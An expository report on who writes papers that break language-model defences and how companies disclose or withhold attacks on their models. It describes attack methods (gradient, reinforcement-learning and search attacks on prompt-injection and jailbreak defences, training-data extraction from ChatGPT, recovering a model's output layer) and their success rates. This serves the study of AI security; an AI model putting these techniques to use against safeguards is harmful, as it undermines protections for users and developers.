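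Tramèr stayed at ETH Zurich and kept working with people inside the companies. He, Carlini, Rando and Jie Zhang wrote the 2025 position paper on how language models had made the field's problems harder to solve and to measure. Kolter's former student Eric Wong became a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Wagner remained at Berkeley.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" broke 13 defences in 2020. The four researchers who wrote it are a fairer sample, though a tiny one, because they weren't selected for the jobs they took later. By the end of 2025, Carlini was at Anthropic, Madry was at OpenAI, Tramèr was in Zurich and Brendel led a research group in Tübingen. Carlini already worked at Google when they wrote the paper, so only Madry had left a university for a company.

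## Who writes robustness papers: author affiliations from 2018 to 2026

Frontier developers employed most of the people who wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, the 2025 paper whose attacks broke twelve defences for language models. University researchers had written most of the earlier papers of this kind. However, companies account for a much smaller share in studies of thousands of AI safety papers, none of which counts robustness papers by employer.

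### Twelve defences and fourteen authors

Nasr and colleagues selected 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and adapted their attacks to each one. Three defences changed the prompt, three trained the model on examples of attacks, four added a separate filter, and two relied on a secret. One of the last two, Data Sentinel, prompts a model to repeat a hidden word and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it from its task, and the defence rejects the text.

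The researchers used four families of attack. Gradient attacks adapt an older method for attacking image models to text, and the researchers still consider them unreliable on language models. In reinforcement learning attacks, a language model writes attempts, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights so that it writes better ones. Search attacks, like the one that defeated Spotlighting, also use a model to write attempts but do not retrain it. For the human attacks, more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand in an online contest. The researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence.

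The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of their developers had reported rates near zero. Meta SecAlign, which trains a model on attacks, had let through 2 percent of a fixed set of prompt injections, but the search attack succeeded against it 96 percent of the time. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed every time against the reinforcement learning attack. PIGuard, a filter, did comparatively well but still failed 71 percent of the time. MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its actions, failed 76 percent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95 percent when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

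The contestants broke every defence they faced. The researchers compared them with the search attack on a smaller set of cases, where the search attack succeeded 69 percent of the time and the contestants 100 percent. But the researchers counted the contestants collectively, so the comparison does not show that a typical contestant would beat the search attack.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the scoring program. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power and used different tests for different defences. Their percentages are therefore good evidence that the defences can be broken, but not of how much computing power that takes or which defence is best.

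Nine of the paper's 14 authors worked at frontier developers: six at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Carlini, at Anthropic. Only two listed a university as their employer, Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich and Harsh Chaudhari at Northeastern University. Two others worked for HackAPrompt, which runs red-teaming contests, and one worked for AI Sequrity Company.

The company authors did much of the central work. Milad Nasr of OpenAI built the reinforcement learning attack, Carlini built the gradient attack, and Chawin Sitawarin of Google DeepMind built the search attack. The three builders of these automated attacks each worked for a different company. Sander Schulhoff and Michael Ilie of HackAPrompt ran the contest. Kai Xiao of OpenAI and Andreas Terzis of Google DeepMind helped organise the collaboration between the laboratories.

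Some of the authors were testing attacks on defences that they or their employer had developed. Sitawarin had helped develop StruQ, one of the defences trained on attacks, and Schulhoff had described Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Model Armor, a filter that failed more than 90 percent of the time, is a Google product.

### The papers of 2018 and 2020

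Carlini also co-wrote the two best-known earlier papers that each broke a batch of defences. He wrote *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) at Berkeley with David Wagner, also of Berkeley, and Anish Athalye of MIT. He wrote *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) at Google with Tramèr of Stanford, Wieland Brendel of Tübingen and Aleksander Madry of MIT.

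| Paper | Defences broken | Authors | At frontier developers | At universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 7 of 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 of 13 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 of 12 | 14 | 9 | 2 |

The share of authors who worked at developers rose from zero in 2018 to a quarter in 2020 and nearly two-thirds in 2025. Carlini's move from Berkeley to Google and then to Anthropic explains little of this rise. Among the other authors, developers employed neither of the two in 2018, none of the three in 2020 and eight of the 13 in 2025. The long author list in 2025 does not explain the rise either, since three of that paper's five main contributors worked at developers.

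The apparent timing of the change depends on the definition of a company paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies a paper as industry-affiliated if a for-profit AI company published it or employed more than half of its authors. Only the 2025 paper meets that definition. Other studies count any paper with at least one company author, which would include the 2020 paper because Carlini was a company author.

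These three papers are too few and too closely connected to represent the field. Carlini worked on all of them and Tramèr on two. Carlini's years at Google may be why so many of his co-authors in 2025 worked there. If a university group had been the first to break a dozen language model defences, the same comparison would have shown no shift. The papers do show that several people who are very good at breaking defences now work for companies that need to protect their own products. They also show that three rival companies let their employees publish such work together.

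### Counting safety papers

Larger studies avoid the problem of hand-picking a few papers, but they classify papers by broad subject and differ in how they handle robustness.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted papers by Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They included papers that a company had published on its website or whose first author worked there, as long as the research could help developers avoid large-scale misuse or accidents. They put each paper in the one category that best fit its title and abstract. Of the 80 papers, 10 (13 percent) were about robustness. Another 19 were about interpretability, which studies how models work internally, and 31 were about methods of training models on human feedback.

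Those ten papers leave out some of the best-known work of the period because the researchers did not count Google Brain, where Carlini worked, until it merged with DeepMind in April 2023. Their definition of robustness also covered more than resistance to attack, such as how a driverless car responds to an unfamiliar stop sign. The study is a useful record of what three companies published, but it contains no university papers, so it can't show what share of robustness research came from companies.

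Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared companies with universities in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 that had authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or at six American universities. They then used a keyword search and a language model to identify the 1,178 on safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for the company.

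By this method, the companies produced 255 safety papers, or 37 percent of the total, and the six universities produced 438. The companies produced about 30 percent of all the generative AI papers, so they published more on safety relative to their generative AI output than the universities did.

In generative AI as a whole, the five companies published about 30 percent of the papers but received about 60 percent of the citations. In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations than any of the six universities. This may be why company research seems to dominate the field even though universities publish more. But citations are an imperfect measure of quality, because a paper about a widely used model may attract them whether or not its methods are especially good.

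The 37 percent figure probably overstates the companies' share worldwide. Strauss and colleagues included five of the largest corporate publishers but only six universities, all in the United States. This left out ETH Zurich and Tübingen, where two of the four people who wrote the 2020 paper now work. The study also had no category for robustness. It put attacks on AI systems under "Privacy and Security", with data privacy and the theft of model weights, and resistance to minor changes in the input under testing and evaluation.

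A more recent count attributes much less of this research to the companies. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, except NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model classified 2,328 of the papers as AI safety from their titles and abstracts. Of these, 298 were on adversarial robustness, 286 on red teaming and 199 on safeguards, for a total of 783, or about a third.

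Google DeepMind employees appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI employees on 74 and Anthropic employees on 51. Together, employees of the three companies appear on at most 232 papers, or about 10 percent of the total.

The post does not break these figures down by subject, but they set an upper limit on the three companies' share. If all 232 papers were about robustness, red teaming or safeguards, the companies would appear on only 30 percent of the papers on those subjects. The people who made the count estimate that they missed around a tenth of affiliations, and correcting for that raises the limit to about 33 percent. The true share is probably well below this, since the companies also publish a lot on interpretability and alignment. Most papers on attacks and defences at these three conferences therefore seem to have had no author from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

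The number of safety papers rose from nine in 2019 to 999 in 2026, and most of the growth came from outside the companies, safety organisations and funders on the post's list. Five of the nine papers in 2019 had a link to one of these, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers with available texts in 2026.

### No count for robustness alone

No published study seems to give industry's share of robustness or jailbreak papers specifically, though the literature is large enough for one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking, lists 116 distinct attacks and 63 defences from 2022 to August 2026. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) draws on a collection of 932 papers about attacks on language models and related safety work, published between early 2023 and mid-2026. Both studies are about techniques rather than employers. Someone could get a first estimate with fairly little work by looking up where the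 first author worked for each of the 179 attacks and defences in *SoK*.

An estimate based on general safety counts would miss much of the older robustness research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) studied 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that the share on AI safety rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. But it put the robustness of narrow models, such as image classifiers, in a separate reliability category. The LessWrong post also has a separate reliability category, which is probably why it counts only nine safety papers in 2019, when research on adversarial images was already well established. Comparing 2019 with 2026 would therefore mix changes in who writes the papers with changes in what counts as safety.

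Both studies also leave out the main computer security conferences, such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where Carlini and Wagner presented one of their best-known attacks in 2017. A proper count would need to include these conferences, as well as papers that researchers put online without submitting them to a conference.

A count of robustness papers by affiliation would also need a baseline, since the companies' share might follow their share of AI research. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) provides one for papers posted online in 2024. Of the 23,341 AI papers whose authors' affiliations were known, 8 percent came only from industry and another 27 percent from industry and universities together, so by this measure it is not unusual for a robustness paper to have a company author.

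*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the percentage of experimental papers with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. If that percentage rose among robustness papers after 2021, it did so against the general trend. The overall fall could mean that universities were publishing more, that companies were withholding more research, or both.

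### Hiring, computing power and access

Hiring explains some of the names on the 2025 paper. Xiao was Madry's doctoral student at MIT before going to OpenAI, and Sitawarin had developed StruQ with Wagner of Berkeley. Other researchers moved from one company to another. Carlini did so in March 2025, and Nasr, who co-wrote Google DeepMind's Gemini paper that May, was at OpenAI by October.

Strauss and colleagues also note that academics constantly move to company laboratories and back. Measuring the effect of hiring would require following a large group of robustness researchers over several years and counting moves in both directions. The group should include doctoral students, who are easy to overlook because they may publish only a few papers before taking a company job.

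Computing power probably matters more now than it did in 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that a person had to adjust them carefully. By 2025, Nasr and colleagues could attack many defences with general search and reinforcement learning programs, though people still did better. A laboratory with more processors can run more of these attacks or train a larger model to write them.

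Gradient attacks can also require a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues point out that the 2023 method from Kolter's laboratory takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries to the model, for a string of only 20 tokens. Universities could evidently do this work, since Kolter's group did. Eric Wong and his colleagues published another attack the same year that needed only about 20 queries, and the most effective attack in Google's tests of Gemini also took few resources. Limited computing power makes some experiments harder for universities, but it hardly keeps them from finding attacks.

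Access to a company's own models explains little about the 2025 paper, because most of the 12 defences came from published research and outsiders could have attacked them too. Of the four filters, only Model Armor was proprietary.

Access matters much more to people who build defences, because they can use the conversations, incident reports and internal test results that Strauss and colleagues say only companies can see. Even so, this access has led to few papers. Only four in their database dealt with moderation and filtering.

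Companies may do more robustness research than they publish. Delaney and colleagues thought that companies were especially likely to leave this work unpublished because attackers could use it to defeat defences. Google DeepMind's stricter publication review could also reduce the number of papers, and Strauss and colleagues found that the company's published output on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. A company's share of published robustness papers could therefore fall even if it doubled its research in the area.

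Hiring therefore seems to best explain the 2025 author list, while computing power probably affected which experiments the researchers could run. Access would explain a shift in research on defences better than a shift in research on attacks.

### What universities still contribute

Universities still publish a great deal of AI safety research. *AI safety*, a statistics page from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a given institution. Carnegie Mellon had 646, Tsinghua University 588, the Chinese Academy of Sciences 494, MIT 452, Stanford 445 and Berkeley 412. Such rankings are sensitive to the data, and another ETO page, *Still a drop in the bucket*, lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the biggest producers. Both rankings cover AI safety research in general, not robustness specifically.

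Many papers with a company author are largely university work. By the LessWrong count, Google DeepMind led only 42 of the 107 safety papers its employees appear on. In AI research more generally, *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) looked at joint papers from two leading conferences and found that most first authors were academics. In this field the first author has usually done most of the work, so counting every paper with a company author as a company paper gives the companies too much credit.

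Strauss and colleagues, by contrast, found surprisingly little co-authorship between their five companies and six universities. The two findings are compatible because they cover different institutions and the LessWrong count includes only safety papers. Much of the collaboration in safety also happens through training programmes such as MATS, where company researchers mentor people from outside their companies. According to the LessWrong post, MATS led 48 papers, more than Google DeepMind.

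*The Attacker Moves Second* relies heavily on university research. Wagner helped develop two of the 12 defences it broke, StruQ and Meta SecAlign. Tramèr helped build AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks the researchers used to test several defences against prompt injection. He and the two HackAPrompt employees also proposed the contest, whose participants broke every defence they attacked.

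## What companies publish, delay and withhold about attacks on their models

Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr co-wrote reports on three well-documented security findings, in 2023, 2024 and 2026. They were at Google DeepMind for the first two and published the third through Anthropic. Each time, the researchers told the owners of the flawed systems before publishing the details, but how long they waited and what they left out varied considerably.

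### ChatGPT's training data, 2023

Language models memorise some of their training text, which can include personal information. In July 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and five universities found a way to make ChatGPT repeat such text. Earlier attacks had recovered so little that ChatGPT appeared about 50 times more private than any previous model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that the new attack made ChatGPT produce training data about 150 times as often as earlier attacks did.

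OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the team looked for proof of the text's origin in long word-for-word matches between ChatGPT's output and nine terabytes of public web text. They recovered more than ten thousand memorised examples and estimated that more queries would yield over ten times as many.

The researchers discovered the flaw on July 11 but did not tell OpenAI until August 30, perhaps partly because they hadn't realised at first that the strange output was training data. Other people noticed the same behaviour in early August and posted about it, also without recognising the output as training data. The researchers then waited the customary 90 days after telling OpenAI before publishing their paper, 140 days after the discovery.

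By then the researchers saw little reason to keep the attack secret. They had found no other commercial model on which it worked, and wanted to warn companies against using language models with private data without extreme safeguards. That warning still applied after OpenAI's patch, because blocking one attack doesn't remove the memorised text from a model.

### Part of a production model, 2024

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered something that OpenAI had chosen not to publish about its own models. The last step in a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

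*z* = *W* × *g*(*p*)

Here *g*(*p*) is the list of *h* internal numbers that the model computes from the prompt *p*, and *W* is a table of weights with one row per token and *h* columns. The vocabulary can have 100,000 tokens, while *h* is often a few thousand. The scores can therefore vary in only *h* independent ways, whatever the prompt. Someone who sees enough scores can work out *h*, the model's width, and reconstruct *W* up to a transformation that can't be determined from the outputs.

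The researchers found that OpenAI's public interface revealed enough information for this attack. For under $20, they recovered the whole layer from two older models, ada and babbage, and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. The researchers saw no immediate practical danger in exposing this one layer, but nobody had previously extracted such precise information from a deployed commercial model.

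"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports no extraction from Google's PaLM-2, although that model's interface was also vulnerable and nine of the paper's 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind. The reason was that only OpenAI had given the researchers advance permission to attack its production models. The researchers deleted the data they had extracted. At OpenAI's request, they also left out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, saying only that OpenAI had confirmed their figure was correct.

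The researchers waited for a fix before publishing, rather than for a set number of days. By the time the paper came out, OpenAI and Google had both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive, and the researchers had sent advance copies to other companies that might be affected. Their disclosure statement gives no dates, so it is unclear how long they waited. Another group independently discovered the same vulnerability at about the same time, which supports the researchers' argument that malicious users would probably have found it too.

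### Software flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

The third case concerns flaws that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found in other people's software. Anthropic's decisions about disclosing these flaws also affect how well outsiders can judge the model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 7, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public.

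More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched, so the researchers described only a few. One was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in the video program FFmpeg for 16 years, though the researchers thought it would be hard to exploit. They said the model had found thousands of other serious flaws, which they did not identify.

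Carlini and colleagues published a hash for some of the unidentified flaws. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a document. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the document or write a different document that gives the same string. When Anthropic later publishes a report, readers can calculate its hash and confirm that the company had that exact text in April. Carlini and colleagues promised to reveal these documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw. They acknowledged that a hash does not prove what a file contains, and that the file could even be empty.

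Outside experts had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89 percent of them. This was weaker evidence than it appeared, because Anthropic sent the most serious-looking findings for checking first, so the 198 were not a random sample. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical by May 22. They confirmed 90.6 percent as real flaws but only 62.4 percent as high or critical.

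Anthropic publishes running totals for its scans of open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) copied some of the first figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so readers can compare them with the November version.

| Open-source findings | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
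| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patches known to Anthropic | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the reported flaws by November, up from 6 percent in May. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

### Checking Anthropic's figures

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information on software vulnerabilities, has followed Anthropic's Glasswing project closely and thinks the results are poor. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Poireault (2026) reported the same figure in the trade press article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

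The ledger's count is much lower than the 629 patches on the dashboard, perhaps because the ledger names a flaw only after its disclosure period ends. Garrity also compared the fixes with all 37,966 candidates, but maintainers could hardly have fixed most of these, because Anthropic had not yet reported them to anyone. Comparing the fixes with the 5,087 reported flaws would be fairer.

He also questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings were real, given that the ledger marked more than 1,600 as duplicates. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic (2026) counts a real bug as a true positive even if somebody else has already reported it.

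A more serious problem is that outside security firms reviewed only some of the findings before maintainers received them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers and warns that these may contain false positives. In one example from Garrity's article, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's later scanning service. They confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine.

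The ledger was also little help for much of the summer because Anthropic did not update it between May 22 and early September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). In June, VulnCheck claimed that Anthropic had not disclosed ten findings that were already past its 90-day deadline. The deadline is useful to outsiders only if they can check whether Anthropic meets it.

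Anthropic plans to shorten the time between reporting a flaw and disclosing it publicly. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days if they are high or critical severity and 45 days otherwise, with possible extensions. The company would generally withhold full technical details for another 30 days after a patch. The change should get warnings to users sooner, but it puts more pressure on maintainers who were already struggling with the old deadline.

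### Papers, blogs and system cards

Peer-reviewed papers generally give other researchers the most usable information. The 2024 paper on stealing a model layer, published at a leading machine learning conference, sets out the mathematics, the costs and a case where the measured width was wrong. Other teams can try the method on open models even though OpenAI and Google have changed their interfaces. But the conference's reviewers could not check a width that OpenAI wanted to keep secret. The published version is also inconsistent, reporting in the text that the full attack worked on all five of OpenAI's models but in a note to the results that the researchers did not carry it out on three of them.

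Company blogs are faster than journals and have no page limit. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team explained the OpenBSD bug on its blog the day the company announced Mythos Preview. But a company controls what appears on its blog and when, and a post that reports research can also help launch a product.

A system card covers many more subjects than a typical paper and usually comes out while people can still use the model it describes. The Mythos Preview card runs to 244 pages and was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. But each developer chooses its own tests and can leave out unflattering ones. VentureBeat reports that when Promptfoo, an outside tester, tried to jailbreak OpenAI's GPT-5.2, its success rate was 4.3 percent at first and 78.5 percent in longer conversations. OpenAI's card had no equivalent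 figures.

### Two results from 2026

In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and jailbreak attempts by staff and outsiders. In its post about preparing Astra for release, the company reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

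Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the testing company that Zico Kolter co-founded. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2 percent of cases with one attempt and 2 percent within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20 percent.

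The table shows what a reader would need to repeat each test, and what the companies supplied alongside the figures.

| What a reader needs | GPT-6 Astra, cyber jailbreaks | Claude Opus 5, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | OpenAI's own set; number and wording missing | Gray Swan's benchmark; number and wording missing |
| Attempts per case | Missing | 1 and 15 |
| How attackers adapted after a failure | Missing | Missing |
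| Scoring | Share of requests refused; treatment of partial answers missing | Share of successful attacks; exact rule missing |
| Filters outside the model | Missing | Missing |
| Comparison | One earlier OpenAI model | Earlier Claude models and rivals' models |

Anthropic's figures are more informative because they cover repeated attempts. The attack success rate rose from 0.2 percent for one attempt to 2 percent over 15. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached about 3 percent, so the successful attacks were presumably concentrated in a few weak spots.

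A second result from the Opus 5 card needs more caution. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent. Real attackers can also look for scenarios the testers didn't think of.

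Outsiders would find it difficult to retest Astra even with OpenAI's full list of requests. OpenAI applies stricter protections to accounts it considers risky, and it could easily classify an account that sends hundreds of jailbreaks that way. The outsider might then be testing a more cautious system than the one OpenAI measured.

The developers could publish most of the information missing from the table at little risk. Successful jailbreaks could help criminals if published, but it is hard to see how criminals would benefit from knowing how many requests OpenAI used, how often it tried each one or how it scored a partial answer.

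### Security and commercial reasons for withholding

The case for withholding is strongest for unpatched software flaws, because once a flaw is public, anyone can use it against people who have no way to fix it. The danger continues after a patch is released, since many users take weeks to install it. Carlini and colleagues showed that Mythos Preview could turn the public record of a patched flaw into a working attack without help, which had taken skilled people days or weeks.

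Jailbreaks are harder to fix than most software bugs because a developer may block one phrasing and miss the next. An attack on one model may also work on a competitor's. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed that developers tell each other privately about serious risks and ways to reduce them. This would warn developers without making the attacks public, but university researchers would still not see them.

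Secrecy can also leave users exposed to flaws that attackers already know about, and it keeps outside researchers from developing better defences. Duplicates on Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which may show how quickly other people find the same bugs. If so, keeping a flaw secret for months protects users less than it once did.

Readers also have to take withheld results on trust. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discovery of so many flaws but found the data odd, and thought it a big problem that Anthropic would not release the details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A company that publishes only a few of thousands of findings can choose the most impressive, and hashes do not prevent this, because they don't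 show how typical the published findings are.

A security reason for withholding details should disappear once someone fixes the flaw, unlike the commercial reasons for Google DeepMind's reported embargo. Anthropic's decision to withhold details about unpatched software meets this standard if the company publishes them when it promised to.

The reason for withholding GPT-3.5 Turbo's width is less clear. OpenAI had already made the attack more difficult, so withholding the number did little to stop anyone repeating it. The width could help someone plan a different attack, but it also gives competitors a clue to the model's size and running costs, and that commercial motive seems stronger.

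There were both security and commercial reasons for Glasswing's confidentiality rules. About 50 partner organisations used Mythos Preview on their own systems, and together they found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about the first month. To protect users, Anthropic published only this total and a few examples. But the partners were the first to ask for the confidentiality agreements, an Anthropic spokeswoman said in a statement quoted by Tech Brew. A software company might want time to fix its products, and might also prefer that customers not learn how many flaws the products had.

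Anthropic later let partners share findings with other companies, regulators, maintainers and the press, as long as they followed responsible disclosure. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* notes that the partners still learned of the flaws before everyone else.

Publishing can also serve a company's commercial interests. Anthropic tells its Frontier Red Team to publicise its findings, and Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". A frightening claim with few details can impress customers and governments more than a full report that experts can criticise. Anthropic's security reasons may still have been true, but being cautious also suited the company.

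### What outsiders may test and publish

Anyone who tests a commercial model needs an account and must accept terms of service that forbid misuse. But testing safeguards usually means asking the model for forbidden content, so automated monitors can flag honest research as misuse. The 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes researchers who feared that their work, or publishing it, would lead to account suspensions or legal action.

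Researchers with friends inside a company can often get permission or have an account restored. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the safe harbor proposal, the speaker said that people without such connections worried about losing access and hurting their chances of a job at the same companies. They may avoid the subject altogether, and a count of published papers would not include the studies they never began.

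The paper proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers acting in good faith or penalise their accounts, even if the results embarrassed the company. In return, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, researchers would have to protect people's privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says that none of the seven leading developers covered in the paper offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

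Developers reasonably worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. Clear rules would help, such as requiring testers to report dangerous results privately and forbidding them to keep harmful material. But somebody still has to decide whether a tester acted in good faith, and a company may not judge that fairly when the tester has just embarrassed it.

A company's promise would not remove every legal risk, because it does not bind prosecutors or other companies. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking digital locks, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act restricts unauthorised access to computers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says some good-faith AI research may still break these laws. Security research has an exemption from section 1201, but a study of bias, for example, might not qualify.

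Developers had adopted only parts of the proposal by 2026. In January 2026 HackerOne, the bug bounty company, launched standard terms that authorise good-faith testing of AI systems and protect the people who do it (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). The terms extended similar ones that HackerOne introduced for ordinary security research in 2022 (SecurityBrief UK, *HackerOne launches safe harbour to protect AI testers*, 2026). They protect a researcher only if the company that owns the system adopts them, and it is unclear which frontier developers have.

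Anthropic's disclosure policy covers ordinary security flaws but lists red-teaming of its models as out of scope. Anthropic also uses the policy to invite reports of jailbreaks by email, so a researcher could reasonably wonder whether finding one was allowed. In a version hosted by HackerOne, Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith but reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide.

Developers offer most outside testers access by application or invitation. Anthropic has a programme for outside researchers and another that lifts some cyber safeguards for vetted security professionals. OpenAI has its red-teaming network and its November agreements with outside assessors. These arrangements can give testers much more access than an ordinary account, but the company decides who takes part. The safe harbour paper objected to this in 2024, and also criticised access programmes for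 their limited funding and narrow range of participants.
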